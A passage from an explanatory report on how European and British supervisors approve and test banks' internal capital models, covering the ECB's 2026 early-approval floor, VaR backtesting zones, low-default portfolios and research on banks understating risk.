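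Until October 2026, a material change could set off a long on-site investigation, and the bank had to run the old and new models side by side while it waited, as Koranyi reported for Reuters. The wait also delayed improvements, including some that the ECB itself had demanded. The EBA said that the number of changes classed as material had strained supervisors and left banks uncertain, according to A&O Shearman's *EBA final draft RTS on changes to the internal ratings based approach* (2026). In March 2026 the EBA proposed new criteria that would class fewer changes as material, but the EU must endorse them before they apply.

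### The ECB's reform of October 2026

Since 1 October 2026, the ECB has offered early approval for material changes to credit models. To qualify, a bank must submit a complete application and be ready to start using the revised model within three months of the decision. The bank's own control function, which can be internal audit or the validation unit, must also credibly confirm that the revised model meets the rules and confirm that the bank has met every obligation from past ECB decisions about the model.

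The ECB lets the bank use the new model quickly but withholds nearly all of the capital saving until inspectors have examined the model on site. Until then, the risk weights may not fall below 98% of their current level, and for an extension they may not fall at all. The bank has to accept this floor when it applies for approval.

Suppose a bank's approved model gives RWA of €10 billion and a revised version gives €8 billion. At 8%, the capital requirement would fall from €800 million to €640 million, a saving of €160 million. With the floor, RWA can fall only to €9.8 billion and the requirement to €784 million. The bank saves €16 million and has to wait for the other €144 million until an inspection has confirmed that the new model justifies the lower requirement.

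The floor protects against a model that lowers capital too far, but it does not catch one that fails to raise capital when it should. If this bank's borrowers have become riskier and a sound revision would give RWA of €12 billion, a flawed revision that gives €10 billion would not trigger the floor. The ECB would have to notice the problem another way, for example by comparing the model with those of similar banks.

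### The case for the reform and the worry about it

The ECB carried out 74 on-site investigations of internal models in 2025, and banks' applications triggered more than 90% of them. Banks therefore largely decided which models were inspected, and a poor model could go uninspected for years if its bank never applied to change it. Under the reform, the ECB intends to inspect models that give unusual results compared with those of other banks, or that may perform poorly when the economy changes.

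How much time this frees is uncertain. The ECB can lift a floor only after an on-site investigation, so a bank with €144 million at stake has a strong incentive to press for one. Some of the queue for investigations may therefore move from before the change to after it.

The larger worry is that supervisors now depend on the bank's own reviewers where an inspector used to check their work. The ECB says that these reviewers have improved, and it credits its review of models between 2016 and 2021 and a repair programme run by the EBA. Yet in August 2023, two years after that review ended, it reported an average of 17 findings per investigation, a third of them of higher severity. Validation was among the weakest areas. Most investigations start with an application, which includes the bank's own validation documents, so many of these faults were probably in models that validators had already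 reviewed. The validators may have reported some of these faults themselves, and the ECB also said that models had generally improved since the review.

The floor makes this dependence less dangerous. If reviewers approve a flawed model that lowers capital, the bank gains at most 2% until the inspectors arrive. The ECB can also refuse early approval in "sensitive cases" and inspect first. KPMG noted that the ECB had not clearly defined these cases, which leaves its supervisory teams some discretion, especially over banks whose control functions have performed badly. KPMG expected control functions to need enough skilled staff for a thorough review, because a signed statement would probably not be enough. It also warned that a later inspection could force a bank to reverse a change it had already made.

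That threat gives reviewers a reason to be careful, but withdrawing a model already in use disrupts the bank far more than turning down an application, so inspectors may come under pressure to accept a doubtful model with conditions. Narring and colleagues said that the ECB would no longer require banks to send confirmation from internal audit or validation when they fix low-severity findings on models.

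Palligkinis, Jo and Demartis (2026), in *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk*, studied the supervision of banks' loans on commercial property. After on-site inspections, banks raised their provisions relative to their loans, and the increases lasted. Targeted reviews brought quick improvements that soon faded. The study did not cover capital models, but it suggests that the ECB would lose something by inspecting on site less often, even if it targeted those inspections better.

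By early December 2026 the procedure had been open for only two months, and the ECB had not published any results. It plans to describe the progress and effects of its reforms in its annual reports on supervision. The most useful figure would be how often on-site inspectors disagree with a control function that had confirmed a model.

### The British process

The PRA has also tried to shorten the wait for approval, but it still reviews a material change before the bank can use it. Under the PRA's *Internal Ratings Based (IRB) model permissions*, which covers applications made since 1 January 2026, a bank first agrees a submission slot with its supervisors. The PRA checks the documents within four weeks and aims to decide on a material change within six months of confirming that the application is complete. For a bank's first permission, it aims to decide within eighteen months and offers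 a named account manager.

These are only targets. The PRA can pause the six-month clock while it waits for further information, and an application resubmitted after feedback counts as a new one. The eighteen months are based on the assumption that the bank has little to put right.

In Britain, the bank whose new model cuts RWA from €10 billion to €8 billion would get no reduction in required capital for about seven months if all went well, and then possibly the full €160 million. In the euro area, it could get €16 million within a few months, but would have no fixed date for the rest. The British method delays good changes for longer, while the euro area's method lets a bank use a poor model for a time, though the floor limits how far the bank's required capital can fall.

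### What supervisors need to know

Under the Basel Committee's market risk rules, supervisors or external auditors who validate a model must confirm that the bank's own validation works, that someone independent has checked the formulas and that the model suits the bank's activities. They must also review the model's test results, and they can ask for its specifications and parameters. This work takes statistical skill, because an inspector who can't follow the statistics has to accept the bank's explanation.

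Supervisors need more than statistical skill, though. To apply the use test, they need people who know how a bank approves and prices loans. Beyer and Kund's finding about data means inspectors also have to trace a figure through the bank's computer systems to check, for example, whether it counts every default. Since the October reform, the ECB's staff also have to judge from the documents whether a control function's confirmation is credible.

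Supervisors do not always have enough such people. National authorities supply most of the ECB's on-site inspectors, and the ECB also brought in external consultants for its large review. Banks compete for the same expertise. KPMG advised them to consider independent outside help with their applications and with strengthening their control functions, so inspectors and the people whose work they inspect may come from the same market.

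## Testing a model against what happened

A supervisor who cannot rebuild a bank's model can still compare the model's forecasts with what happened. For trading portfolios, the Basel Committee has made this comparison a routine test with fixed consequences for capital requirements. Models of loan losses are much harder to test because defaults are few and slow to appear.

### Counting exceptions

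The test covers the latest 250 trading days, roughly a year. The bank compares each day's profit or loss with the one-day 99% VaR its model forecast, and a loss larger than the VaR counts as an exception. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average.

The bank has to count exceptions in two ways, and the larger count decides the outcome. One count uses its *actual* result, which includes trades made during the day that the model could not have known about. The other uses its *hypothetical* result, the one the model tried to forecast, which is what the bank would have made or lost by keeping the previous evening's positions. A day for which the bank cannot calculate a result or a VaR also counts as an exception, so missing data does not help a bank pass.

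Both results leave out fees and commissions. Fee income arrives steadily, so a bank that adds it to its trading results reports smaller losses and fewer exceptions. This used to be common. In *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson found that most banks validated their market risk models against figures that included fees, commissions and intraday trading revenue.

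If every day has the same probability *p* of an exception, and one day's result does not affect the next, the chance of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days follows the binomial distribution:

$$P(k) = \binom{250}{k}\,p^{k}\,(1-p)^{250-k}$$

For an accurate model, *p* is 1%. The chance of no exceptions is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1%. The chance of exactly one is 250 × 0.01 × 0.99 to the power of 249, or 20.5%. Adding the chances of two, three and four exceptions brings the total to 89.2%, which leaves 10.8% for five or more.

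Now suppose the model's VaR is too low and covers losses on only 97% of days. It will average 7.5 exceptions a year, but it has a 12.8% chance of producing four or fewer. A supervisor who rejected every model with five or more exceptions would therefore reject 10.8% of accurate models and accept 12.8% of these inaccurate ones. Raising the cut-off to seven would reduce wrongful rejections to 1.4% but increase wrongful acceptances to 37.5%. Smaller errors are harder to detect. A model that covers losses on 98% of days averages twice as many exceptions as an accurate one, yet it would pass the cut-off of five 43.9% of the time.

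The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* rejects a single threshold because a year contains too few bad days to separate good models from moderately bad ones.

### Three zones and a rising multiplier

The committee sorts results into a green zone (0 to 4 exceptions), an amber zone (5 to 9) and a red zone (10 or more). The table gives the chance that a model lands in each zone, calculated from the committee's probabilities.

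| Share of days the VaR really covers | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model almost never reaches the red zone, so a red result is strong evidence that the model is inaccurate. An amber result is ambiguous, and the committee wants supervisors to hear the bank's explanation before they act. The bank must document and explain every exception, whatever the zone.

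The bank multiplies its modelled capital figure by a multiplier that depends on its zone and number of exceptions. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone. It rises to 1.70 at five exceptions, 1.76 at six, 1.83 at seven, 1.88 at eight and 1.92 at nine. In the red zone it is 2.00, and the supervisor may also withdraw permission to use the model. Leaving aside the other parts of the charge, a bank whose model gives €100 million holds €150 million in the green zone, €170 million after five exceptions and €200 million after ten.

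The increases are meant to restore the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the VaR covers only 98% of days. If trading results followed a normal distribution, the 99% loss would be about 1.13 times the 98% loss, which roughly matches the increase from 1.50 to 1.70. Real trading results have more extreme losses than the normal distribution predicts, and the Basel Committee also took this into account when it chose the increases.

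About one accurate model in nine falls into the amber zone each year, and the bank using it may then have to hold more capital. The multiplier never falls below 1.50, however cautious the model is, so the test does not flag a VaR that is twice as high as it should be.

### Testing each trading desk

A bank-wide total can hide a bad model on one desk behind good results elsewhere. *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data* (Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier, 2007) studied daily results from four business lines at one large international bank. According to a later summary by two Federal Reserve economists, O'Brien and Szerszen, the VaR figures helped predict how much the next day's results would swing, but were inaccurate for some business lines.

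The current Basel rules therefore also test each desk. A desk must switch from its model to the standardised approach if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. An accurate model would average about three a year at the 99% level and six at the 97.5% level. The limits are generous, perhaps because losing the model is a heavier penalty than a higher multiplier. By the committee's probabilities, a desk whose 99% VaR covers only 95% of days would stay within the limit of 12 about half the time.

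A desk must also pass the *profit-and-loss attribution test*, which can expose a faulty model before any large loss. A risk model usually values positions more simply than traders' systems do, and it may omit some of the prices that affect those positions. The test uses two statistics to compare the daily profits and losses from the two systems over 250 days.

The *Spearman correlation* measures whether the two series rank the days in the same order, from worst loss to best gain. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* statistic measures the largest gap between their distributions. The test needs both because the Spearman correlation doesn't detect errors in scale. A risk model that captured exactly half of every gain and loss would have a Spearman correlation of 1, but for normally distributed results its Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, well into the red zone.

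A desk is in the green zone if the correlation is above 0.80 and the gap is below 0.09. It is in the red zone, and can no longer use its model, if the correlation is below 0.70 or the gap is above 0.12. A desk between the two zones keeps its model but must hold extra capital. If the desks that pass account for less than 10% of the bank's market risk capital, the whole bank loses the use of models for market risk.

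The Basel Committee lets supervisors relax these rules in a crisis that hits several banks at once. Desks may then keep their models despite many exceptions, provided the banks update the models quickly. Moving every desk to the standardised approach mid-crisis could do harm, but the relief also applies when the test has produced its clearest evidence.

### When almost nobody defaults

Suppose a bank has lent to 200 creditworthy companies and estimates their annual probability of default (PD) at 0.05%. At that rate, the chance of a year without any defaults is 0.9995 to the power of 200, or 90%. If the true PD is four times as high, 0.2%, the chance is still 67%. A year without defaults is the most likely result in both cases, so it is only weak evidence for the lower figure.

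With the formula and assumptions used earlier (a loss given default of 40% and R of 20%), a bank would need about €64 million of capital for €10 billion of these loans at a PD of 0.05%, and about €181 million at 0.2%.

Waiting for more data helps only slowly. If defaults were independent, a supervisor would need eight years in a row without a default to rule out a PD of 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level. But a portfolio whose true PD is 0.05% would have only a 45% chance of going eight years without a default, so a bank with an accurate estimate would probably fail this test.

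Pluto and Tasche (2005), in *Estimating Probabilities of Default for Low Default Portfolios*, asked instead how high the PD could be without making a clean record implausible. With *n* independent borrowers and no defaults, the highest PD that is still plausible at a confidence level γ is:

$$p = 1-(1-\gamma)^{1/n}$$

For 800 borrowers, this gives 0.09% at 50% confidence, 0.29% at 90% and 0.86% at 99.9%. For the bank with 200 companies, it gives 0.35% at 50% confidence and 1.1% at 90%. Even the lower figure is seven times the bank's own estimate.

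The answer therefore depends heavily on the confidence level, which someone has to choose, and on how strongly borrowers tend to default together. For 700 borrowers without a default, Pluto and Tasche's 90% upper bound on the default probability is 0.33% if defaults are independent, but 0.96% if borrowers have the lowest correlation that the Basel formula for company loans then used. The bound is higher because, when defaults tend to happen in the same years, a year without any may only mean that the economy did well.

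Critics found Pluto and Tasche's bounds too conservative, but banks seem to use the method widely, according to *Bayesian estimation of probabilities of default for low default portfolios* (2011). The paper's alternative starts from an assumed range of PDs and updates it with the data, so nobody has to choose a confidence level. The results resemble Pluto and Tasche's bounds at confidence levels between 50% and 75% when defaults are weakly correlated, and at higher levels when the correlation is stronger.

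### What supervisors use instead

Banks raised the problem of scarce default data with the Basel Committee soon after Basel II, and the committee responded with *Validation of low-default portfolios in the Basel II Framework* (2005). The present rules require every estimate of the probability of default to draw on at least five years of data from at least one source, with a representative mix of good and bad years. A bank must also add a margin of conservatism that grows with the likely range of error. A bank with scarce data should therefore have to hold more capital, which gives it a reason to collect more data.

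Pooling data with other banks can help a lot. If ten banks each lent to 200 different companies, the pool would have 2,000 borrowers. The chance of a year with no defaults would be about 37% at a PD of 0.05% but only about 2% at 0.2%, so a single year of data could distinguish between the two. Pooling helps less if the banks lend to many of the same companies, or if all the data come from prosperous years. The Basel Committee also requires a bank to show that the other banks' rating systems and criteria are comparable with its own.

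Another substitute is to compare the model with benchmarks such as agency ratings, expert judgement and market prices, including the extra interest investors demand on a company's bonds. Agreement between the model and a benchmark proves little, because a rating agency may also have too few defaults to go on.

If a bank still can't test its estimates against defaults, the Basel Committee accepts that benchmarking, process checks and a review of how the model was developed may together satisfy the supervisor.

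### How real banks' VaR models performed

Researchers have run the trading test on real banks, and the results look reassuring until a crisis. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) used daily results and VaR forecasts from six large US banks, mostly for January 1998 to March 2000. Accurate models should have produced about 36 exceptions over the roughly 3,640 bank-days, but the banks had 16.

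Fourteen of the 16 exceptions fell between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large US hedge fund nearly collapsed. The banks had two exceptions in the other months, over more than 3,200 days. Only one bank had five or more exceptions during the crisis, so the other five banks would have stayed in Basel's green zone throughout.

The losses were large, however. At three of the banks, the average exception exceeded the VaR by more than two standard deviations of the bank's daily results. If results were normally distributed, a loss even one standard deviation beyond a 99% VaR should happen on about one day in 2,500. Basel counts exceptions regardless of size, so one of €1 adds as much to the total as one of €100 million.

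Berkowitz and O'Brien gave several reasons why the forecasts were otherwise so cautious. The banks' profits included fees, which their VaRs left out. Some banks added up separate VaRs for currencies, interest rates and other risks as if every market would have its worst day at once. The test also penalises only a VaR that is too low, which gives a bank a reason to set it high.

Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found even more caution in Canada. In data from the annual reports of the six largest commercial banks, they found two exceptions in 7,354 trading days, against 74 expected. They estimated that the banks overstated their VaR by between 19% and 79%, and attributed this to extreme caution and a failure to allow for diversification.

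Caution of this kind did not protect banks in 2007. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied five large US banks before and during the financial crisis. At the four banks with full data up to May 2007, losses exceeded VaR on between 0% and 0.4% of days, and the average VaR was roughly double what it needed to be. From June 2007, losses exceeded VaR on between 2.7% and 10% of days at the five banks, or about 7 to 25 exceptions in 250 days. The bank with the fewest exceptions would have been in the amber zone, and the bank with the most would have been well into the red zone.

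Two banks did especially badly. Their average VaR during the crisis was no more than 30% of the loss it was supposed to estimate. At one of them, the worst loss exceeded the VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR.

These samples are small and cover mainly large banks in North America, but in all of them exceptions are rare for years and then come close together.

### Why calm periods mislead

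O'Brien and Szerszen found that the exception rate over the whole period did not differ significantly from the correct 1% at four of the five banks. Too few exceptions in the calm years roughly offset too many in the crisis. A supervisor who saw only the overall rate would have judged most of these models accurate, but a separate test of whether exceptions were spread evenly over time rejected every bank's model.

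The cause is how banks estimate VaR. Most of the five applied past market movements to their present positions, and the banks' records of those movements covered about three years on average. After a long calm period, such a record contains few days with large market movements. When markets become volatile, the new losses enter the record one day at a time, so VaR rises far too slowly.

Suppose daily results are normally distributed and their standard deviation suddenly doubles while the VaR stays the same. The daily chance of an exception rises from 1% to about 12%. The bank would need about 41 trading days, on average, to record five exceptions and enter the amber zone, and about 82 to reach the red zone. By then it would already have taken losses whose risk the model had understated.

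Berkowitz and O'Brien built a much simpler model that adjusted faster than the banks' own models. It forecast each bank's VaR only from the bank's past daily results, giving more weight to recent swings. For four of the five banks with exceptions in the 1998 crisis, its VaR rose 80% to 250% compared with the three months before, while the banks' own figures changed by −20% to +30%. Over the full period, it performed about as well as the banks' detailed models and usually required less capital.

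In 2007 and after, models of this type again did better than the banks' own. They were still inaccurate, with exception rates well above 1%, and they overreacted to single large losses. They also cannot show which positions are dangerous, so they work better as a check on a large model than as a replacement for it. Supervisors could run this check easily, since it needs only the bank's daily results.

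### The capital figure itself

A passed backtest is evidence that a model's one-day VaR was not far too low under the past year's conditions. The capital requirement depends on much rarer losses. For market risk, it is based on expected shortfall, the average loss beyond VaR, over periods longer than a day. The committee backtests the one-day VaR because a bank's positions change too much over longer periods for a fair comparison. Expected shortfall is also hard to estimate in a crisis. O'Brien and Szerszen's estimates were close to actual average losses beyond VaR before the financial crisis but well below them during it.

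For loans, the gap is wider. Suppose a bank's capital would fail in one year in a hundred instead of the intended one in a thousand. The bank would still have an 82% chance of surviving twenty years, compared with 98% if it met the standard. No bank has a record long enough to test the one-in-a-thousand figure directly, so supervisors test the formula's inputs, such as the PDs, and take the formula itself on trust.

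A count of exceptions also does not show why a model failed. A bank that deliberately chose a low estimate of risk can have the same count as one that made an honest mistake.

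## Theory and data on whether banks understate risk in their models

To separate deliberate understatement from honest mistakes, economists have identified the banks that would gain most from low risk estimates and checked whether those banks' estimates are lower than other banks' for the same or similar risks.

### When a low estimate pays

Understating risk pays if the yearly saving is larger than the chance of detection in that year multiplied by the penalty:

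$$S > q \times P$$

Here S is the saving, q the yearly chance of detection and P the penalty. Suppose an honest model would require a bank to hold €800 million of capital, and an optimistic one €400 million. If a euro of capital costs the bank five cents a year more than a borrowed euro, the optimistic model saves it €20 million a year. With a 10% chance of detection each year, the honest model is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds €200 million. If capital costs ten cents more, as in the earlier example of loan pricing, the penalty has to exceed €400 million.

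The ECB's fines totalled €44.3 million over seven years, far less than that. A limitation costs a bank more than a fine, but if it only corrects the model, the bank ends up where an honest bank would have been from the start and keeps what it saved in the meantime. Revocation is no worse for this bank if the standardised approach would also require €800 million. The threat of losing the model therefore deters a bank only if an honest model would also save it money compared with the standardised approach.

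The inequality leaves out some consequences of understating risk that are hard to quantify. Executives can lose their jobs, investors may stop trusting the bank's figures, and a bank that believes its own low estimate undercharges its borrowers. The inequality also assumes that banks decide to understate risk, when they may do it more out of habit. A modelling team can understate risk without writing down a number it knows to be false if it tries five defensible methods and keeps the one with the lowest capital requirement.

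### What the formal models add

Supervisors cannot inspect every model every year. Prescott (2004), in *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation*, concluded that they should concentrate on the banks that report the least risk, rather than those that report the most, because a risky bank gains by reporting low risk while a safe bank gains nothing by reporting high risk. The inequality gives a rough idea of how much checking each bank needs. With a penalty of €100 million, a model that saves a bank €20 million a year calls for a 20% yearly chance of detection, and one that saves €2 million calls for only 2%.

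Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, showed that a supervisor that has trouble identifying or punishing dishonest banks may also need a minimum capital requirement that ignores reported risk, because it reduces what a bank can save by lying. Suppose a leverage rule requires the bank in the example to hold at least €500 million of capital, whatever its model's output. The optimistic model then frees only €300 million, the saving falls to €15 million a year, and a penalty of €150 million is enough.

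A higher minimum capital requirement also puts more of the shareholders' money at risk. Limited liability means they can lose only what they have put in, so owners with little at stake have less to fear from a bad outcome. And a higher requirement leaves the bank with more capital to pay a fine, which a supervisor cannot collect from a bank that has nothing left.

*Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (Colliard, 2019) presents a theoretical model in which banks choose among risk models and supervisors can audit the choice at a cost. In this model, the best policy is to make capital requirements less sensitive to modelled risk than they would be if audits were free. Banks then gain less from a low risk estimate, so they are less tempted to understate risk and supervisors need fewer audits.

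Colliard also found that a national supervisor may knowingly tolerate biased models when its preferred capital ratios differ from those an international body has set. An authority that thinks the agreed requirement is too high for its economy can lower it in practice by examining banks' models less closely. The inequality treats detection as a matter of chance, but here it depends partly on whether the supervisor wants to find the bias.

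Colliard disagreed with Blum about leverage limits, at least in earlier versions of the work. In *Rational blinders*, banks constrained by a leverage ratio or a floor on risk weights cut their lending. Interest rates then rise, which makes lending more profitable for other banks, and they respond by adopting optimistic models. The risk in the whole system may increase. Blum's argument concerns the bank that the rule constrains, while Colliard's concerns the effects on its competitors, so both could be right, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

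Colliard's 2015 version favoured penalties for banks that report low risk and then suffer abnormal losses. Basel's backtesting multiplier is a fairly weak penalty of this kind. Suppose a bank lowers its VaR by about 12%, so that it covers losses on 98% of days instead of 99%. If trading results are normally distributed and modelled capital falls in proportion to VaR, the bank holds 12% less capital until the exceptions accumulate. After that, by the committee's probabilities, its average multiplier is about 1.66, against 1.53 for an honest bank, so it still holds about 4% less capital. The supervisor's questions and the threat of losing approval to use the model have to provide the rest of the deterrent.

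Colliard added that the penalty needs to change when the doubt is about a bank's estimates of very rare losses. A bank that lowers only its estimate of extreme losses will have no more exceptions than before. When an extreme loss occurs, the bank may fail, and a penalty would then no longer matter to it. *Banks Next Top Model* (2022) therefore treats the capital requirement and the penalty for misreporting as one decision. Raising the capital requirement without raising the penalty makes understatement more attractive.

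*Regulating a model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2019) describes a drawback of close supervision. In its theory, a bank can build several models and choose which to show the regulator. The regulator can find the others by monitoring the bank, but a bank that expects this builds fewer of them. A model developer who knows that an inspector will read every abandoned version has a reason not to try a method that might give a higher risk figure, so the bank ends up knowing less about its own risks.

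Leitner and Yilmaz concluded that heavy monitoring is worthwhile when the bank's private gain from extra information is either high or low. This is probably because a bank with a lot to gain will build models even under heavy monitoring, and a bank with almost nothing to gain would build few even if the regulator left it alone.

### One portfolio, many answers

Two banks may report different risk weights because one has safer customers. Regulators can rule out that explanation by asking every bank to run its own model on the same hypothetical portfolio.

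The Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013) compared 15 international banks' results for the same diversified portfolio of mostly simple positions. The results differed substantially, and about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors applied to the banks' figures. These multipliers usually raised capital requirements, but supervisors seldom disclosed them, so an investor comparing two banks could not have known that part of the gap came from stricter supervision.

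A larger exercise that year covered 17 banks in nine jurisdictions and included more complicated positions. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) reported that, for the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the implied capital requirement was between 24% and 30% of the mean. If the average requirement were €100 million, a typical bank's would be €24 million to €30 million higher or lower.

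The committee then recalculated each bank's VaR with the same length of data, the same scaling and the same method of calculating the percentile, which reduced the variation by about a third. The rest came from differences in the banks' estimates of how much the same positions would have gained or lost on past days. The banks also disagreed about how far risks offset one another. On the largest portfolio, one bank's VaR was 60% below the sum of its separate VaRs, and another's was 87% below.

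The committee did not judge which bank was right or how much variation was acceptable. It considered some variation healthy, because banks that all use the same model may all act on the same mistake.

For loans, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) used supervisory data from more than 100 major banks and compared 32 banks' risk estimates for governments, banks and companies. Most of the variation in average risk weights came from real differences in what the banks owned. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier but disagreed about how risky they were. This disagreement could move an outlier's capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer to it.

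The estimates agreed most closely for companies and least for governments, which almost never default. A bank with few defaults to learn from can arrive in good faith at almost any low estimate, as Pluto and Tasche's bounds illustrate. Scarce data also make it harder to challenge an estimate that the bank chose because it was low.

The EBA now runs such comparisons every year. The latest market risk exercise, reported in *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (EBA, 2026), covered all 43 EU banking groups with an approved market risk model. The EBA measures spread as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. A spread of 14% would arise, for instance, if a quarter of banks reported a VaR below €8.6 million and a quarter reported one above €11.4 million for the same portfolio.

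The table gives the average spread for three measures. *Stressed VaR* applies the market movements of a turbulent period to today's positions, and the *incremental risk charge* covers the risk that a traded bond's issuer defaults or loses its credit rating.

| Exercise | VaR | Stressed VaR | Incremental risk charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18% | 29% | 49% |
| 2021 | 27% | 31% | 43% |
| 2022 | 21% | 28% | 45% |
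| 2023 | 16% | 21% | 42% |
| 2024 | 14% | 21% | 44% |
| 2025 | 14% | 27% | 43% |

Banks' estimates have converged for VaR, which they can test every day, but hardly at all for the incremental risk charge, which depends on rare events. Estimates of stressed VaR vary partly because each bank picks its own period, and the spread narrows when the EBA looks only at banks that use 2008–2009 as their stress period. The spread in a rough measure of total capital was 21%, and it fell only to 19% when the EBA applied the same multiplier to every bank.

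Some of the spread is error. The EBA found ratios of stressed VaR to ordinary VaR that it could explain only as errors. It also sent national supervisors a list of outliers to investigate, and they judged most of the deviations justified.

A bank gains nothing by understating the risk of a hypothetical portfolio. But it runs the portfolio through the model that sets its actual capital requirement, so any bias already in that model will affect the result. The test cannot detect a bias that all the banks share, because the EBA's spread would be the same if every bank reported a VaR 20% too low.

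### Two estimates for the same loans

The EBA (2026) has also begun to compare the PDs banks use to calculate capital with those they use to calculate provisions in their accounts. Among 42 banks with advanced models for company loans, the median bank's accounting PD was 81% of its regulatory one. For mortgages the figure was 63%. A bank that set its regulatory PDs below its own best guess would have accounting PDs above its regulatory ones, as about a quarter of banks did.

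Regulation causes much of this gap, because regulatory PDs must include a margin of conservatism and cannot fall below a floor. A high accounting PD need not indicate manipulation, since accounting estimates are supposed to respond faster when the economy worsens. A lower accounting PD also means smaller provisions and higher profits, so the accounting figure is not a neutral benchmark.

The same report shows that default rates on most types of retail lending have risen since 2022, and that banks' regulatory PDs have in some cases risen less. Some delay is normal, because these PDs are averages over many years. But the EBA said they may have become less cautious, and it told supervisors to check that the averages include enough bad years.

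### German loans before and after approval

Honest errors should sometimes overstate risk and sometimes understate it, and they should be unrelated to how much capital a bank saves. Researchers have used these two expectations to look for bias in records of real loans and trades.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied individual loans in Germany around the introduction of model-based capital requirements. They concluded that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they had more to gain. In an earlier version, Behn and colleagues estimated that actual default rates exceeded the banks' regulatory estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point.

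That is a large error for a PD. On the earlier €10 billion portfolio, with the same loss given default and correlation, a bank that reports a PD of 1% needs about €540 million of capital. If the true PD is 1.5%, it should hold about €700 million, and if it is 2%, about €825 million.

One objection is that German banks adopted these models shortly before the financial crisis, and an estimate meant as a long-run average will look too low in a bad period. The way supervisors introduced the models helps to answer this. They certified them one portfolio at a time, as Behn and colleagues explained in a summary for the Cato Institute, a US think tank, so for a while the same bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its models and others whose requirements did not.

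*Risk weights, lending, and financial stability*, an earlier paper that used the German credit register, found no such error in the PDs of loans still under the traditional approach. Banks estimated PDs for these loans too, but a low estimate reduced capital requirements only for loans under the model-based approach. If a recession had caused the error, it should have appeared in both groups.

The comparison is imperfect because portfolios were not assigned to the new regime at random. A bank would want to start with the portfolios where its models gave the greatest capital saving, and those would include the ones whose PDs were too low by accident. This could produce some underprediction without anyone adjusting a figure. The bank is short of capital whether the error is accidental or deliberate, but the cause matters for deciding whether to punish the bank or repair the model.

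### One borrower, several banks

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, accounted for the possibility that some banks have safer customers by studying US loan syndicates, in which several banks each provide part of the same loan and report their own estimates of the borrower's risk to regulators. Banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower.

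The result held when Plosser and Santos compared each bank with itself over time, so it does not simply reflect a few banks that are always optimistic. The gap was larger for large, risky and opaque borrowers. Large and risky loans tie up the most capital, and an opaque borrower's true risk is hardest for a supervisor to establish, so both sides of the inequality imply a larger gap for these borrowers.

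In the 2014 version, Plosser and Santos found portfolio-level differences in PD of up to one percentage point. For a typical loan portfolio, that would raise the Tier 1 ratio (a bank's best-quality capital divided by its RWA) by as much as 33%, which requires RWA to be 25% lower. Santos's slides, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, give 20% as the largest reduction in RWA. These are upper limits, and the ordinary bank's bias is smaller.

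Two banks can still honestly disagree about a company's risk, because one may know the company better. But if low-capital banks had better information, their risk estimates should track the interest rates on the loans more closely. Plosser and Santos found that low-capital banks' estimates were lower and tracked those rates less closely.

This does not rule out carelessness. A bank short of money may spend less on the staff and data behind its models, and weak models with a few optimistic assumptions could produce the same result. Causation may also run partly the other way, since a bank that becomes too optimistic about its borrowers will lend more and let its capital ratio fall.

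### Trading losses when capital is low

Banks may also understate their trading risk, which can be checked by counting exceptions, the days when losses exceed the bank's own value-at-risk (VaR) estimate. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, found that banks had substantially more exceptions in the quarter after their equity capital fell. Their first draft (2014) reported that a fall of one standard deviation in equity led to three times as many exceptions. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading operations and when the financial system was under strain. A World Economic Forum column, *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015), concluded that banks' risk figures are least informative when accuracy matters most.

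Turbulent markets could explain this without any dishonesty. They reduce a bank's capital and also cause losses larger than a slow-adjusting VaR model predicts, so low capital and exceptions would occur together. O'Brien and Szerszen's results for 2007 show how slowly the models can adjust.

Begley and colleagues addressed this objection by using a break in the Basel rules, where the expected benefit of underreporting changes abruptly. One example is the jump in the capital multiplier at the fifth exception. Markets have no reason to change at the same point. The researchers found that banks' behaviour around such a break supported a causal link between the wish to save capital and underreporting. This is better evidence of motive than the tripling, although it applies to banks near the break and may not describe the rest.

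A bank can also lower its VaR by changing its calculation method, without altering any inputs. For *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova collected data by hand on the methods banks used to calculate market risk. Reported risk differed systematically with the simulation method, the holding period and the amount of past data, and banks with little equity tended to choose the less conservative options. Banks with a lenient simulation method reported lower market risk although their actual market risk was higher. Each of these options can be permissible on its own, so a validator who checks only whether a method is acceptable will not object.

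### Risk weights after approval

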